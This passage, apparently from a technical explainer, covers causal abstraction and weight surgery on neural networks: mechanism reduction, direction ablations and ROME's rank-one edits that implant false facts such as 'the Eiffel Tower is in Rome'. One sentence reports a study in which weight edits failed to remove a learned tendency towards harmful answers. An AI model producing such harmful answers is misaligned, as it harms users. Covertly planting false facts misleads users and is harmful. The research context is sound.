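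An edit can pass the test and still require a new arrow in the high-level model. Suppose the toy network has another input $Z$, which is 0 or 1 and appears in the high-level model as a true/false variable $Y_Z$. The edit $M = X + 2Z$ then corresponds to $Y_M = (Y_X \text{ or } Y_Z)$. Massidda and colleagues exclude this edit because they don't allow new causes, whereas *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) allows any new mechanism that doesn't create a cycle.

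### When the lost detail matters

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) states the same requirement for unedited models and calls it the abstract invariance condition. In its example, claims are approved with probability 0.9 under one cheap insurance plan, 0.1 under another cheap plan, and 0.9 under an expensive plan. An analyst who groups the plans by price cannot say how a cheap plan affects a claim, because the two cheap plans have different effects. The edit $M = X + 1$ makes a network that satisfied this condition violate it.

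Xia and Bareinboim also propose a way to continue after a violation. Their projected abstractions treat the lost detail as randomness, so the high-level mechanism returns a distribution instead of a value. After the edit $M = X + 1$, for example, $Y_M$ would be True half the time when $Y_X$ is False, provided the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common. The mechanism therefore depends on how common each input is. The same dependence appears in the insurance example, where one company sells mostly the better cheap plan and the other mostly the worse one. The probabilities in the paper imply that claims under cheap plans succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. If an edit to a language model only had a counterpart of this kind, the edited entry would return "Rome" with a probability that changes with the mix of prompts. That may be a useful summary of the model's behaviour,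 but it would not count as replacing the entry.

In real networks, unlike the toy network, most variables lie between the aligned groups. The condition for soft abstraction covers all internal settings, including arbitrary values of these leftover variables, so a group that reads from them would fail the test even in a network that works perfectly. The solution is to remove the leftover variables before applying the test, by substituting their mechanisms into the mechanisms that read them. Xia and Bareinboim describe this operation as projecting a model onto fewer variables. For example, if the attribute $A$ in the table of facts aligns with the residual stream at the final token, projection makes the $W_{proj}$ of every earlier layer part of the mechanism of $A$. Editing one of those matrices then counts as editing that mechanism.

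### The test for a linear layer

For a linear layer we can turn the test into a condition on the matrix. Suppose the high-level model keeps one number from the input, $t \cdot x$, and one number from the output, $s \cdot y$, where $y = Wx$. The output number depends on the input only through $t \cdot x$ exactly when

$$W^\top s = m\,t$$

for some number $m$, and the high-level mechanism is then multiplication by $m$. Massidda (2024), in *Frameworks for Representing and Learning Abstract Causal Models*, gives a closed-form criterion for linear models, which reduces to this one when no variable in a group causes another variable in the same group.

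Adding a rank-one update $uv^\top$ changes the left-hand side to $m\,t + (s \cdot u)\,v$, which is still a multiple of $t$ in only two cases. If $s \cdot u = 0$, the edit moves the output in a direction that the high-level model omits, so the high-level model does not change. If $v = c\,t$ for some number $c$, the edit depends on the input only through the quantity that the high-level model includes, and the multiplier changes from $m$ to $m + c\,(s \cdot u)$. Any other rank-one update has no counterpart in the high-level model.

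In the two-by-two layer from the previous section, the first output was $y_1 = 2x_1$, so a high-level model that keeps only $x_1$ and $y_1$ has the mechanism "multiply by 2". The edit that changed the top row from (2, 0) to (3, −1) has no counterpart in this model, because $v = (1, -1)$ is not a multiple of $t = (1, 0)$. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 1) now give 9 and 8, although the high-level model represents both as $x_1 = 3$. Changing the row to (3, 0) would have had a counterpart, "multiply by 3". Neither edit affects a high-level model that keeps $x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2$, because neither changes $y_2$.

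An update found by optimisation in thousands of dimensions will almost never have a $v$ exactly parallel to $t$, so nearly every edit would fail the exact test if the high-level variables were real numbers. Edits pass more easily when many activations translate to the same value, such as "at least 2" or "Rome", because a small error then often leaves the translated value unchanged.

### Interventions that change kind between levels

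In the toy example, all four edits are soft interventions on the network, but $M = X + 2$ amounts to the hard intervention that fixes $Y_M$ to True. Massidda and colleagues give a similar example with whole numbers. The network computes $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ copy the inputs $E_1$ and $E_2$. Each high-level variable $Y_i$ represents only whether $X_i$ is even. A product is even when at least one factor is, so the high-level mechanism is $Y_3 = (Y_1 \text{ or } Y_2)$. If we change the mechanism of $X_2$ to $2E_2$, $X_2$ still depends on its input but is always even, so this soft intervention on the network fixes $Y_2$ to True in the high-level model.

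The change can also go the other way. In another example from the paper, the network adds two bits $X_1$ and $X_2$. It computes a carry bit, $X_3 = (X_1 \text{ and } X_2)$, and a ones bit $X_4$, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The high-level model has a single variable for the sum, $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$, aligned with both bits through $\tau = 2X_3 + X_4$. Now fix $X_4$ to 1, which is a hard intervention on the network. The carry bit still works, and it equals the product of the inputs, so the formula for the counterpart gives

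$$Y_3 = 2Y_1Y_2 + 1$$

The high-level model now computes 0 + 0 = 1, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 3. It has a new mechanism that still depends on both inputs, even though the researcher clamped only one bit.

How someone changes a network doesn't determine what kind of change this makes to the high-level model. Setting part of an activation by hand can install a new rule, and a weight edit can make a high-level variable constant.

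### Different mechanisms that give the same answers

Massidda and colleagues needed the condition on all internal settings because of a problem they call ambiguity. Their weaker definition, low soft abstraction, compares only complete runs. Suppose the high-level model allows two different replacements for a variable that give the variable the same value on every input and have the same range of outputs. Under the ambiguity theorem, the intervention map $\omega$ is then not unique, because swapping the two replacements gives another map that meets the weaker definition equally well.

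Their example again uses even and odd numbers. The network computes $X_1 = U_1$, $X_2 = U_2(X_1 + 1)$ and $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If $X_1$ is odd, $X_1 + 1$ is even and so is $X_2$, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are never both odd. An edit then changes the mechanism of $X_3$ to $X_1 + X_2$. At the high level, where True means even, the new mechanism could be either "$Y_1$ equals $Y_2$" or "$Y_1$ and $Y_2$".

| Y₁ | Y₂ | Occurs on some input | Y₁ equals Y₂ | Y₁ and Y₂ |
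|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | yes | True | True |
| True | False | yes | False | False |
| False | True | yes | False | False |
| False | False | no | True | False |

The rules differ only in the last row, which no input reaches. Testing the edited network on every possible input therefore cannot show which rule the edit installed, because the network's answers would be right under both. Soft abstraction can distinguish the rules because it also covers the last row. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, their sum is 2, which is even, so only "$Y_1$ equals $Y_2$" is correct.

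A researcher can reach that row with one interchange intervention in the edited network. The researcher runs the network with $U_1 = 1$, so that $X_1 = 1$, and overwrites $X_2$ with 1, the value it takes when $U_1 = 0$ and $U_2 = 1$. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that such interventions are restricted to values that actual inputs produce. This one meets that restriction because each of the two values occurs on some input, even though they never occur together.

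In the four-variable table of facts, the attribute depends only on the subject and the relation, and a prompt can combine any subject with any relation, so enough prompts would in principle determine the whole edited table. The problem returns if the high-level model also has a variable for the subject's row. Suppose that no other subject in the table has exactly the Eiffel Tower's height. One replacement rule could give "Rome" whenever the row contains that height, and another only when the row also contains the city Paris. The rules agree on every subject, so no number of correct answers after an edit can distinguish them. But if a researcher builds a row with the tower's height and the city Seattle, the first rule gives "Rome" and the second gives "Seattle".

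### Abstractions that hold only on some inputs

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, raises a related problem for unedited networks. Its network has two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An intermediate variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The post considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. If we align $Y_1$ with the wrong input, $X_2$, the model still correctly predicts both runs and the effect of setting $X_3$ by hand. According to the post, it therefore counts as a valid abstraction under the post's own definition and similar ones, such as that of Geiger and colleagues. The error appears only on an input like (1, 0), where the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs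 1.

One commenter replied that this is unavoidable. For any network and any limited set of inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on a new one, so every causal description needs assumptions about the inputs. The post's author agreed and gave a simpler version of the construction, but said the main point was that the description gets the mechanism wrong even on inputs where it predicts correctly. Another commenter would accept explanations that hold only on a narrow range if they state the condition, here $x_1 = x_2$. The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

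Suppose someone wants to edit the network so that its output no longer depends on $Y_1$. The description suggests cutting the connections that leave $X_2$, but this does not change the output, even on the two permitted inputs.

Soft abstraction solves the puzzle if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate variables with two values each, because the condition then covers the setting (1, 0) and the wrong alignment fails. If they instead form a single variable whose only values are (0, 0) and (1, 1), an option the post allows in a footnote, the wrong alignment passes. The author doubts that there is an easy fix, which seems right in the single-variable case because nothing in the model then distinguishes the two inputs.

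Other definitions cover a wider range of inputs. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, explain that the choice of input distribution can hide a mismatch between mechanisms. They use Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion of a uniform transformation, which must hold for every distribution over the network's inputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) measures an abstraction's error across several environments as well as across interventions, whereas earlier work usually fixed the environment. Either approach would reveal the wrong alignment if (1, 0) were among the possible inputs. But even when every input is covered, what an edit installed can remain ambiguous, because the two rules in the example with $X_1 + X_2$ agree on every input.

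### What tests with hard interventions leave open

In the original toy network, $M = X$, and the high-level model correctly predicts the translated result of every hard intervention. We can set $X$ to any of its values or $M$ to any number. The edit $M = X + 1$ still has no counterpart in the high-level model. No hard intervention on the original network could have revealed this, because none of them involves the new mechanism.

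The same is true of almost any useful abstraction. If two states $x$ and $x'$ translate to the same high-level value, and the next variable has at least two high-level values, some new mechanism sends $x$ and $x'$ to different high-level values. In a linear layer, a weight change can do this whenever $x$ and $x'$ are not multiples of each other, because for any two outputs we choose, some matrix maps $x$ to the first and $x'$ to the second. So an abstraction that groups activations together allows weight edits that it cannot describe.

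Even when the edited mechanism has a counterpart, the rest of the network may not respond to the edit as the high-level model predicts. Suppose a further variable $N$ in the toy network is the twos digit of $M$ in binary. For $M$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the digit is 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the high-level model can treat $N$ as indicating whether $M$ is at least 2. After the edit $M = X + 2$, the high-level model predicts that $N$ will always be 1. But the inputs 2 and 3 now give $M$ = 4 and 5, which are 100 and 101 in binary, so $N$ is 0. Interchange interventions in the original network could not have revealed this mismatch, because no input there makes $M$ larger than 3.

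Massidda and colleagues show that if the original network satisfies the condition for soft abstraction at all internal settings, an intervention can change the high-level mechanisms only of those variables whose groups it touches, so we only have to check the edited group. Few claims about language models meet this standard, because researchers usually check them on activations that ordinary prompts produce. Projection also spreads an edit over more than one mechanism. If the edited MLP's output can reach later layers by a route that bypasses the activations aligned with $A$, then $W_{proj}$ is also part of the mechanism of the answer $O$, and the edit may change how the model turns attributes into answers.

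## Weight surgery that carries out a chosen replacement exactly

We can choose a replacement first and then work out the weights that carry it out. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, does this for the hidden units of a trained network. The method replaces some units with constants or with affine functions of the remaining units (weighted sums plus a constant). It then deletes the replaced units and adjusts the next layer's weights so that the network runs as if those units were still there with their new mechanisms. Engineers call deleting units pruning and use it to make networks smaller and faster. Asiaee also treats the smaller network as a high-level model of the original.

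### Folding a replacement into the next layer

Suppose the next layer computes $u = Wa + b$ from the hidden activations $a$, and let $W_j$ be the column of $W$ that multiplies unit $j$. If we clamp $a_j$ to a constant $c$, the unit always contributes $cW_j$. We can therefore delete its column and add this constant to the bias:

$$b' = b + c\,W_j$$

If we instead replace $a_j$ with $\theta_0 + \sum_p \theta_p a_p$, where $p$ runs over the retained units, the constant part goes into the bias and the rest goes into the columns of those units:

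$$W'_p = W_p + \theta_p W_j, \qquad b' = b + \theta_0 W_j$$

A small example has three hidden units and two outputs, $u_1 = a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3$ and $u_2 = a_2 + 3a_3 + 1$. The column of unit 3 is (−1, 3). The last column of the table gives the outputs for an input that produces the activations (4, 0, 3).

| Mechanism of a₃ | u₁ after folding | u₂ after folding | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 1 and 10 |
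| Constant 2 | a₁ + 2a₂ − 2 | a₂ + 7 | 2 and 7 |
| 1 + 0.5a₁ | 0.5a₁ + 2a₂ − 1 | 1.5a₁ + a₂ + 4 | 1 and 10 |

Clamping unit 3 is a hard intervention. The affine replacement is a soft intervention under Geiger and colleagues' definition, which allows unit 3 to gain a new cause, in this case another unit in the same layer. Whether either change also replaces a high-level mechanism depends on the alignment.

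Both folds are exact for every value of $a_1$ and $a_2$ because the next layer is linear in $a_3$. The hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP meet this condition because they feed only into $W_{proj}$, with no nonlinearity in between. Asiaee points out that a constant that differs between token positions cannot be folded into a bias. For an attention head, such a replacement would need a stored table of additions and a fixed sequence length.

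### Estimating the cost of a replacement

A fold can carry out a replacement exactly and still ruin the network's answers. To estimate the damage in advance, Asiaee approximates the error to second order in $\delta$, the difference between the new and old activations:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\,g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta\,\right]$$

Here $g$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the chosen error measure with respect to the replaced activations, and the average is taken over a sample of inputs.

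The formula becomes simple when the error is the squared change in the logits, the scores from which the network computes its output probabilities, and the logits depend linearly on the unit. Clamping unit $j$ to $c$ then changes the logits by $(c - a_j)W_j$. The best constant is the unit's mean, and the expected squared change is exactly

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert W_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ are logits, and four equally common inputs produce the activations (0, 0, 1), (0, 6, 1), (4, 0, 3) and (4, 6, 3).

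| Unit | Values | Variance | Squared length of column | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 or 6 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The score selects unit 1 for removal, and clamping that unit to its mean leaves the larger logit unchanged on all four inputs. Variance-based pruning, an existing method that ranks units by variance alone, would remove unit 3, and removing it changes the larger logit on two of the four inputs. Asiaee shows that variance-based pruning follows from the same formula under the stronger assumptions that the first derivatives are zero and the second derivatives are equal across inputs and units.

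Another problem with ranking by variance is that the ranking depends on how units are scaled. If unit 3 is a ReLU, we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's function. This raises the unit's variance from 1 to 100 and moves it from the first candidate for removal to the last, although its score stays at 10.

Asiaee tested this on two image classifiers, a small convolutional network (ConvNet) trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. Asiaee rescaled each unit of the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, selected the half to keep before and after, and measured the overlap as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. On the ConvNet, variance-based selection had an overlap of 0.35, about the same as two random halves (0.33), while the score based on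 logit changes had an overlap of 1.0. On ResNet-56, the overlaps were 0.37 and 1.0. The 1.0 follows from the algebra, so the test is informative mainly about how badly variance does. After the strongest rescaling, the ConvNet's IIA was also 0.131 higher with the logit score than with variance. However, ordinary training may not produce such extreme differences in scale, and without the rescaling the two methods perform almost equally well.

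### A lower bound on interchange intervention accuracy

Asiaee treats the reduced network as a high-level model, using a translation map $\tau$ that drops the replaced units and leaves the others unchanged. This map is fixed in advance, so a flexible search for an alignment cannot inflate the IIA. The test swaps retained activations in both networks and checks whether the two networks still predict the same class.

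Let $D$ be the expected squared difference between the two networks' logits after a swap. The margin is the gap between the original network's two highest logits after the same swap, and $M(t)$ is the probability that it is at most $t$. Asiaee proves that for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - M(2\epsilon) - \frac{D}{\epsilon^2}$$

If no logit differs by more than $\epsilon$, the margin between the top two can shrink by at most $2\epsilon$, so the top class stays the same if the margin exceeds $2\epsilon$. The last term bounds the probability that some logit differs by more than $\epsilon$. If every margin is at least $\gamma$, the bound becomes $1 - 4D/\gamma^2$.

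In the example, clamping unit 3 gives $D = 10$, so guaranteeing an IIA of 0.9 requires margins of at least 20. The four inputs have margins between 1 and 9, which are too small for the bound to guarantee anything. The proof uses only the two sets of logits, so it also applies to a network with an edited fact.

### How well the reduced networks match the originals

Asiaee measured IIA after 2,000 random interchange interventions in each setting, without any retraining:

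| Network | Selection or replacement | 75% of units kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Logit score | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| ConvNet | Variance | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| ConvNet | Random | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |
| ConvNet | Affine replacement | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.217 |
| ResNet-56 | Logit score | 0.628 | 0.369 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-56 | Variance | 0.620 | 0.361 | 0.152 |

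The logit score beats variance by less than 0.01 in most settings, and on the ConvNet the differences at 75% and 50% are not statistically significant. IIA falls by much more than this as units are removed. A network can also keep its accuracy while its IIA falls. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a network that lost half the units of its last hidden layer still classified 98.0% of test images correctly, but its IIA was only 0.78.

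Affine replacement did worse than removing units at random, even though it is more flexible. The three-unit example suggests a possible reason. On its four inputs, $a_3$ always equals $1 + 0.5a_1$, so the affine replacement changes no output. But the replacement relies on this correlation, which breaks when a swap changes $a_1$ alone. If we start from (0, 6, 1) and set $a_1$ to 4, the original network keeps $a_3$ at 1 and outputs 15 and 10, while the reduced network recomputes $a_3$ as 3 and outputs 13 and 16, so it picks the other class.

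This cannot be the whole explanation, because affine replacement also failed without swaps. In a test on DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet-100, Asiaee removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the hidden neurons in the last MLP. Affine replacement reduced accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%, while the logit score, variance, weight magnitude and random selection all kept accuracy between 83.2% and 84.6%. Asiaee's explanation is that affine functions can overfit the sample used to choose them. On MNIST, with 64 of 512 units kept, affine functions raised IIA by about 0.05 compared with constants but moved the output probabilities further from the original ones.

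Ten epochs of fine-tuning then brought every version of DeiT-Tiny to within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, and random selection gave the best single result, 85.3%. Asiaee therefore doesn't use these results, each from a single run, to rank the methods. Fine-tuning also changes mechanisms that the surgery left unchanged, so the recovered network differs from the original by more than the chosen replacement.

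The estimate of the harm from replacement covers only one layer at a time, and its simplest version adds up the harm from individual units as if they did not interact. In the ConvNet they interact strongly. In random blocks of 32 units, the second derivatives linking different units made up most of the matrix $H$, with a ratio of 0.849 on a scale from 0 to 1. One variant chooses each unit's constant separately, using the derivatives of the classification loss. Recomputing its scores partway through the removal raised IIA from 0.584 to 0.614 with half the units kept.

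### Removing a direction from an output matrix

An editor can also clamp a combination of neurons. Let $r$ be a vector of length 1 in the space of activations $a$ that a matrix $W$ reads. Replacing $W$ with $W(I - rr^\top)$ changes the output to

$$W(I - rr^\top)a = Wa - (r \cdot a)\,Wr$$

The edit removes exactly the part of the output that depended on $r \cdot a$, which is equivalent to clamping $r \cdot a$ to zero in the input to $W$. Adding $cWr$ to the bias clamps it to $c$ instead. If $r$ points along a single neuron, the edit sets that neuron's column of $W$ to zero.

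Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies deleting a direction from the output matrices through which attention heads and MLPs write to the residual stream. For a single component, editing the matrix has the same effect as leaving the weights alone, removing the direction from the activation during the run, and recomputing everything downstream. The two methods are equivalent because the activation is already fixed when the matrix multiplies it. In five small transformers, their results differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. The difference reached 6.6 logits when Khemais estimated the direction separately for each method, so the exact match requires using the same direction in both.

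### When a deletion turns a rule into a constant

The transformers in these experiments had four layers and learned a synthetic task. Each prompt lists keys with their values, and the network has to return the value of one requested key. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows the real key (format A) or a scrambled one that the network has to unscramble (format B). A network that doesn't use the marker makes a characteristic error on one of the formats.

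Khemais models this with a score $s(x)$ that is positive when the network reads the key as in format A and negative when it reads it as in format B. The model rests on three assumptions:

- The edited components add terms to the residual stream, each in a fixed direction and with a strength that depends on the input.
- Deleting one term leaves all the others unchanged.
- The score is a linear function of the final stream plus a constant.

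The paper also assumes that these terms span few directions, but no theorem needs this.

Suppose two matching prompts, one in each format, have scores of 5 and −3. If the deleted terms contributed +4 to the first score and −4 to the second, both scores become 1, and the network classifies both prompts as format A. The collapse theorem shows that, in general, both scores move to their original average exactly when the deleted contributions are equal and opposite and nothing that remains distinguishes the two prompts. In a high-level model with a variable for the format, this deletion is a hard intervention that fixes the variable to A. But the editor hasn't chosen that value, because it depends on the sign of the average. Scores of 3 and −5 would have given B.

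Interchange interventions don't predict the effect of a deletion. Suppose the score $s$ is the sum of two terms, each of which equals 1 on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second, so that the scores are 2 and −1. Copying one term from the first prompt into the second raises the second score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Deleting the same term raises the score only to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. The effect of copying depends on how much the term differs between the prompts, whereas the effect of deletion depends on its value on one prompt. In one trained network, copying the output of the first layer's MLP between formats flipped 85% of answers, but after Khemais edited the weights that produce this output, the network still answered 57% of prompts in the affected format correctly.

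### Where the additive model breaks down

Editing an attention head also changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, because the MLP receives the head's output through a normalisation step. Let $\eta$ be the vector that the edit removes from the head's output, $h$ the residual stream that enters the normalisation, and $f$ the combined function of normalisation and MLP. The MLP's output then changes by $f(h - \eta) - f(h)$, which the additive model assumes is zero. Khemais derives this term exactly. It is approximately linear in $\eta$, with an error that grows at most with the square of $\eta$'s length if the curvature of $f$ is bounded. The term is zero if the edit changes only the MLP.

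To test the theory, Khemais deleted 39 combinations of components from the five networks. The larger the gap between the predicted score and the edited network's score, the less often the model predicted the network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). The correlation was −0.90 on a second task with a smaller network. A cutoff on this gap separated the model's successes from its failures in the first 14 combinations, but 9 of the full 39 violated it, and Khemais withdrew it. A version of the collapse theorem that tolerates small deviations applied to only 10% of the tested cases, although both prompts were on the predicted side in 44.5%.

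A larger deletion can reverse the effect of a smaller one instead of strengthening it. In one network, after Khemais removed a single direction from one attention head, the network unscrambled keys that needed no unscrambling in 93% of the format A prompts tested. After Khemais also edited the MLP in the same layer, the network made the opposite error and used scrambled keys without unscrambling them in 97.7% of the format B prompts tested.

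Edits in several layers also interact, because an earlier edit changes the input to later components. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) measured this on the same five networks. The median effect was 0.59 logits between layers and 0.31 within them, and the two often partly cancelled. The paper also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on prompts where one named person gives something to another. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais silenced the six components that mattered most. The score difference between the two versions of the prompt shrank to between 17% and 40% of its original size for four pairs, but only to 76% for the fifth. The theory therefore describes part of what happens in a real model but does not yet predict the outcome of a given edit there.

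### What exact surgery requires

All the exact results above assume a known unit or direction, a linear layer that reads it, and a replacement the editor chose beforehand. A direction in the residual stream itself fails the second condition, because later layers read the stream through a normalisation that depends on the length of the whole vector. A clamp on such a direction therefore generally can't be folded exactly into those layers' weights.

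An editor can instead remove the direction from every matrix that writes to the stream, as well as from the embeddings and biases. The stream then has no component along that direction at any layer, but later layers may carry the same information along another direction. The component can also return if the editor misses a source. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports three weight edits that failed to remove a tendency towards harmful answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

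Exact surgery to make a network say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome requires knowing which direction at the token "Tower" represents the tower, and which MLP output would make later layers produce "Rome". Someone making the edit knows only the answer the network should give, so an editing method has to estimate both.

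## Rank-one edits of a stored fact

ROME gets both estimates from the network. It records the activations that the tower's name produces, searches for an MLP output that makes later layers produce "Rome", and changes one matrix so that it maps those activations to that output. Because the change has rank one, we can also calculate how it affects the matrix's output for every other input.

### An MLP output matrix as a memory

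As before, the MLP output is $m = Wk$, where $W$ is the edited layer's $W_{proj}$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The key $k$ represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value $m$ stored under it holds properties of that subject.

To store many pairs, we put the keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values into the columns of $V$, and look for a $W$ with $WK \approx V$. We can match any set of values exactly only if the keys are linearly independent, so there can be no more keys than a key has entries. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that *ManiEdit* (2026) edits, a key has 18,944 entries. With more keys than that, we can generally only minimise the total squared error, and the best $W$ satisfies

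$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

Nobody can list the keys and values that a network learned in training, but ROME needs only $C = KK^\top$, the uncentred covariance of the keys (computed without subtracting their mean). Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys that the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL produces on Wikipedia text. They sample all kinds of tokens, not just the names of subjects.

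### How ROME chooses the key and the value

Meng and colleagues first choose a layer to edit. In GPT-2 XL they use layer 18 of 48, where they located the centre of the MLPs' effect by causal tracing. This method corrupts the subject and then restores single activations.

ROME computes the key $k_*$ by running the network on short random texts that end in the subject's name, recording the key at the last token of the name, and averaging the results. The averaging helps the edit work in different contexts. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on the ROME paper's benchmark falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

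For the value $v_*$, they set the MLP output at that token to a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

$$-\log P_{m:=z}\big(\text{Rome} \mid \text{prompt}\big) + D_{KL}\Big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\Big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\Big)$$

The first term, averaged over the random texts, makes "Rome" more probable after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". In the second term, $p'$ is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is a", and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the model's predictions for that prompt have changed. This term discourages a $z$ that erases the model's information about what kind of thing the tower is.

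ROME thus chooses $v_*$ by searching over hard interventions on one activation. It changes $W$ only in the last step, so that the layer computes $v_*$ from $k_*$ without an intervention. A whole edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### Deriving the update

The new matrix $W'$ should return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

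We handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry per output. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. The old matrix satisfies $WC = VK^\top$, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$$

If $C$ is invertible, then $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

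$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying $C$ by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so an estimate of $C$ up to a constant is enough.

The derivation assumes that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, which there is little reason to expect of a network trained to predict the next token. The formula doesn't depend on this assumption. For any $W$, ROME's edit gives $k_*$ its new value with the smallest possible total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys, $\lVert (W' - W)K \rVert^2$.

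### One entry or one row

The intended high-level counterpart is the lookup function $F'_A$ defined earlier, which returns "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower's city and agrees with the old table everywhere else. To test whether edits achieve this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. It also includes paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects that shared the old answer, as the Louvre might for the Eiffel Tower.

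After a single ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of the edited statements and 96.4% of the paraphrases. It gave the old answer the higher probability for 75.4% of the neighbour prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer's $W_{proj}$ on the same statements reduced this figure to 40.4%.

These results fit a change to one entry, but the neighbour prompts test only other subjects with the same relation, not other properties of the edited subject. ROME averages the key over texts that don't mention the relation, so $k_*$ addresses the Eiffel Tower's whole row in the table, and $v_*$ replaces that row. Whether the other entries in the row stay the same depends on the optimisation of $v_*$, which penalises changes only to the predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a".

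That protection can fail. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this kind of error essence drift and found less of it in the larger GPT-J.

### The leak onto other keys

For any other key $k$, the formula gives

$$W'k = Wk + p(k_*, k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p(k_*, k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

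The output for $k$ changes by $p$ times the change in the output for $k_*$. The factor $p$ is 1 for $k_*$ itself, and it can be negative or greater than 1 for other keys.

A made-up memory with two inputs and one output shows how the leak depends on $C$. Let $W = (1, 1)$, and let the stored keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. We want to change the value for $k_1$ to −1.

| Matrix | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ | Output for (0, 1) |
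|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Edited with C = I, (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Edited with C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ, (−1, 2.5) | −1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

When $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction is the dot product of $k_1$ and $k_2$, 0.6. The output for $k_1$ falls by 2, so the output for $k_2$ falls by 1.2. When $C$ includes both keys, $C^{-1}k_1$ is (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to $k_2$, so the second fact doesn't change. But the output for the key (0, 1), which $C$ doesn't include, changes more than it does with the identity matrix.

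The total leak over the stored keys, the sum of $p(k_*, k_j)^2$, is $1/s$, where $s = k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$. If $k_*$ is one of the stored keys, it contributes 1 to this sum and the other keys contribute $1/s - 1$. In the last row of the table $s = 1$, so the edit does not leak to $k_2$. When a subject's key resembles many others, $s$ is small and editing that subject disturbs the other keys more.

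*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured $p$ between 128 subjects from CounterFact in 11 language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had pairs with a clear overlap. The values clustered more sharply around zero in larger models. The paper summarises this trend with kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution and not its width, so we can't infer the size of a typical leak from the scaling result.

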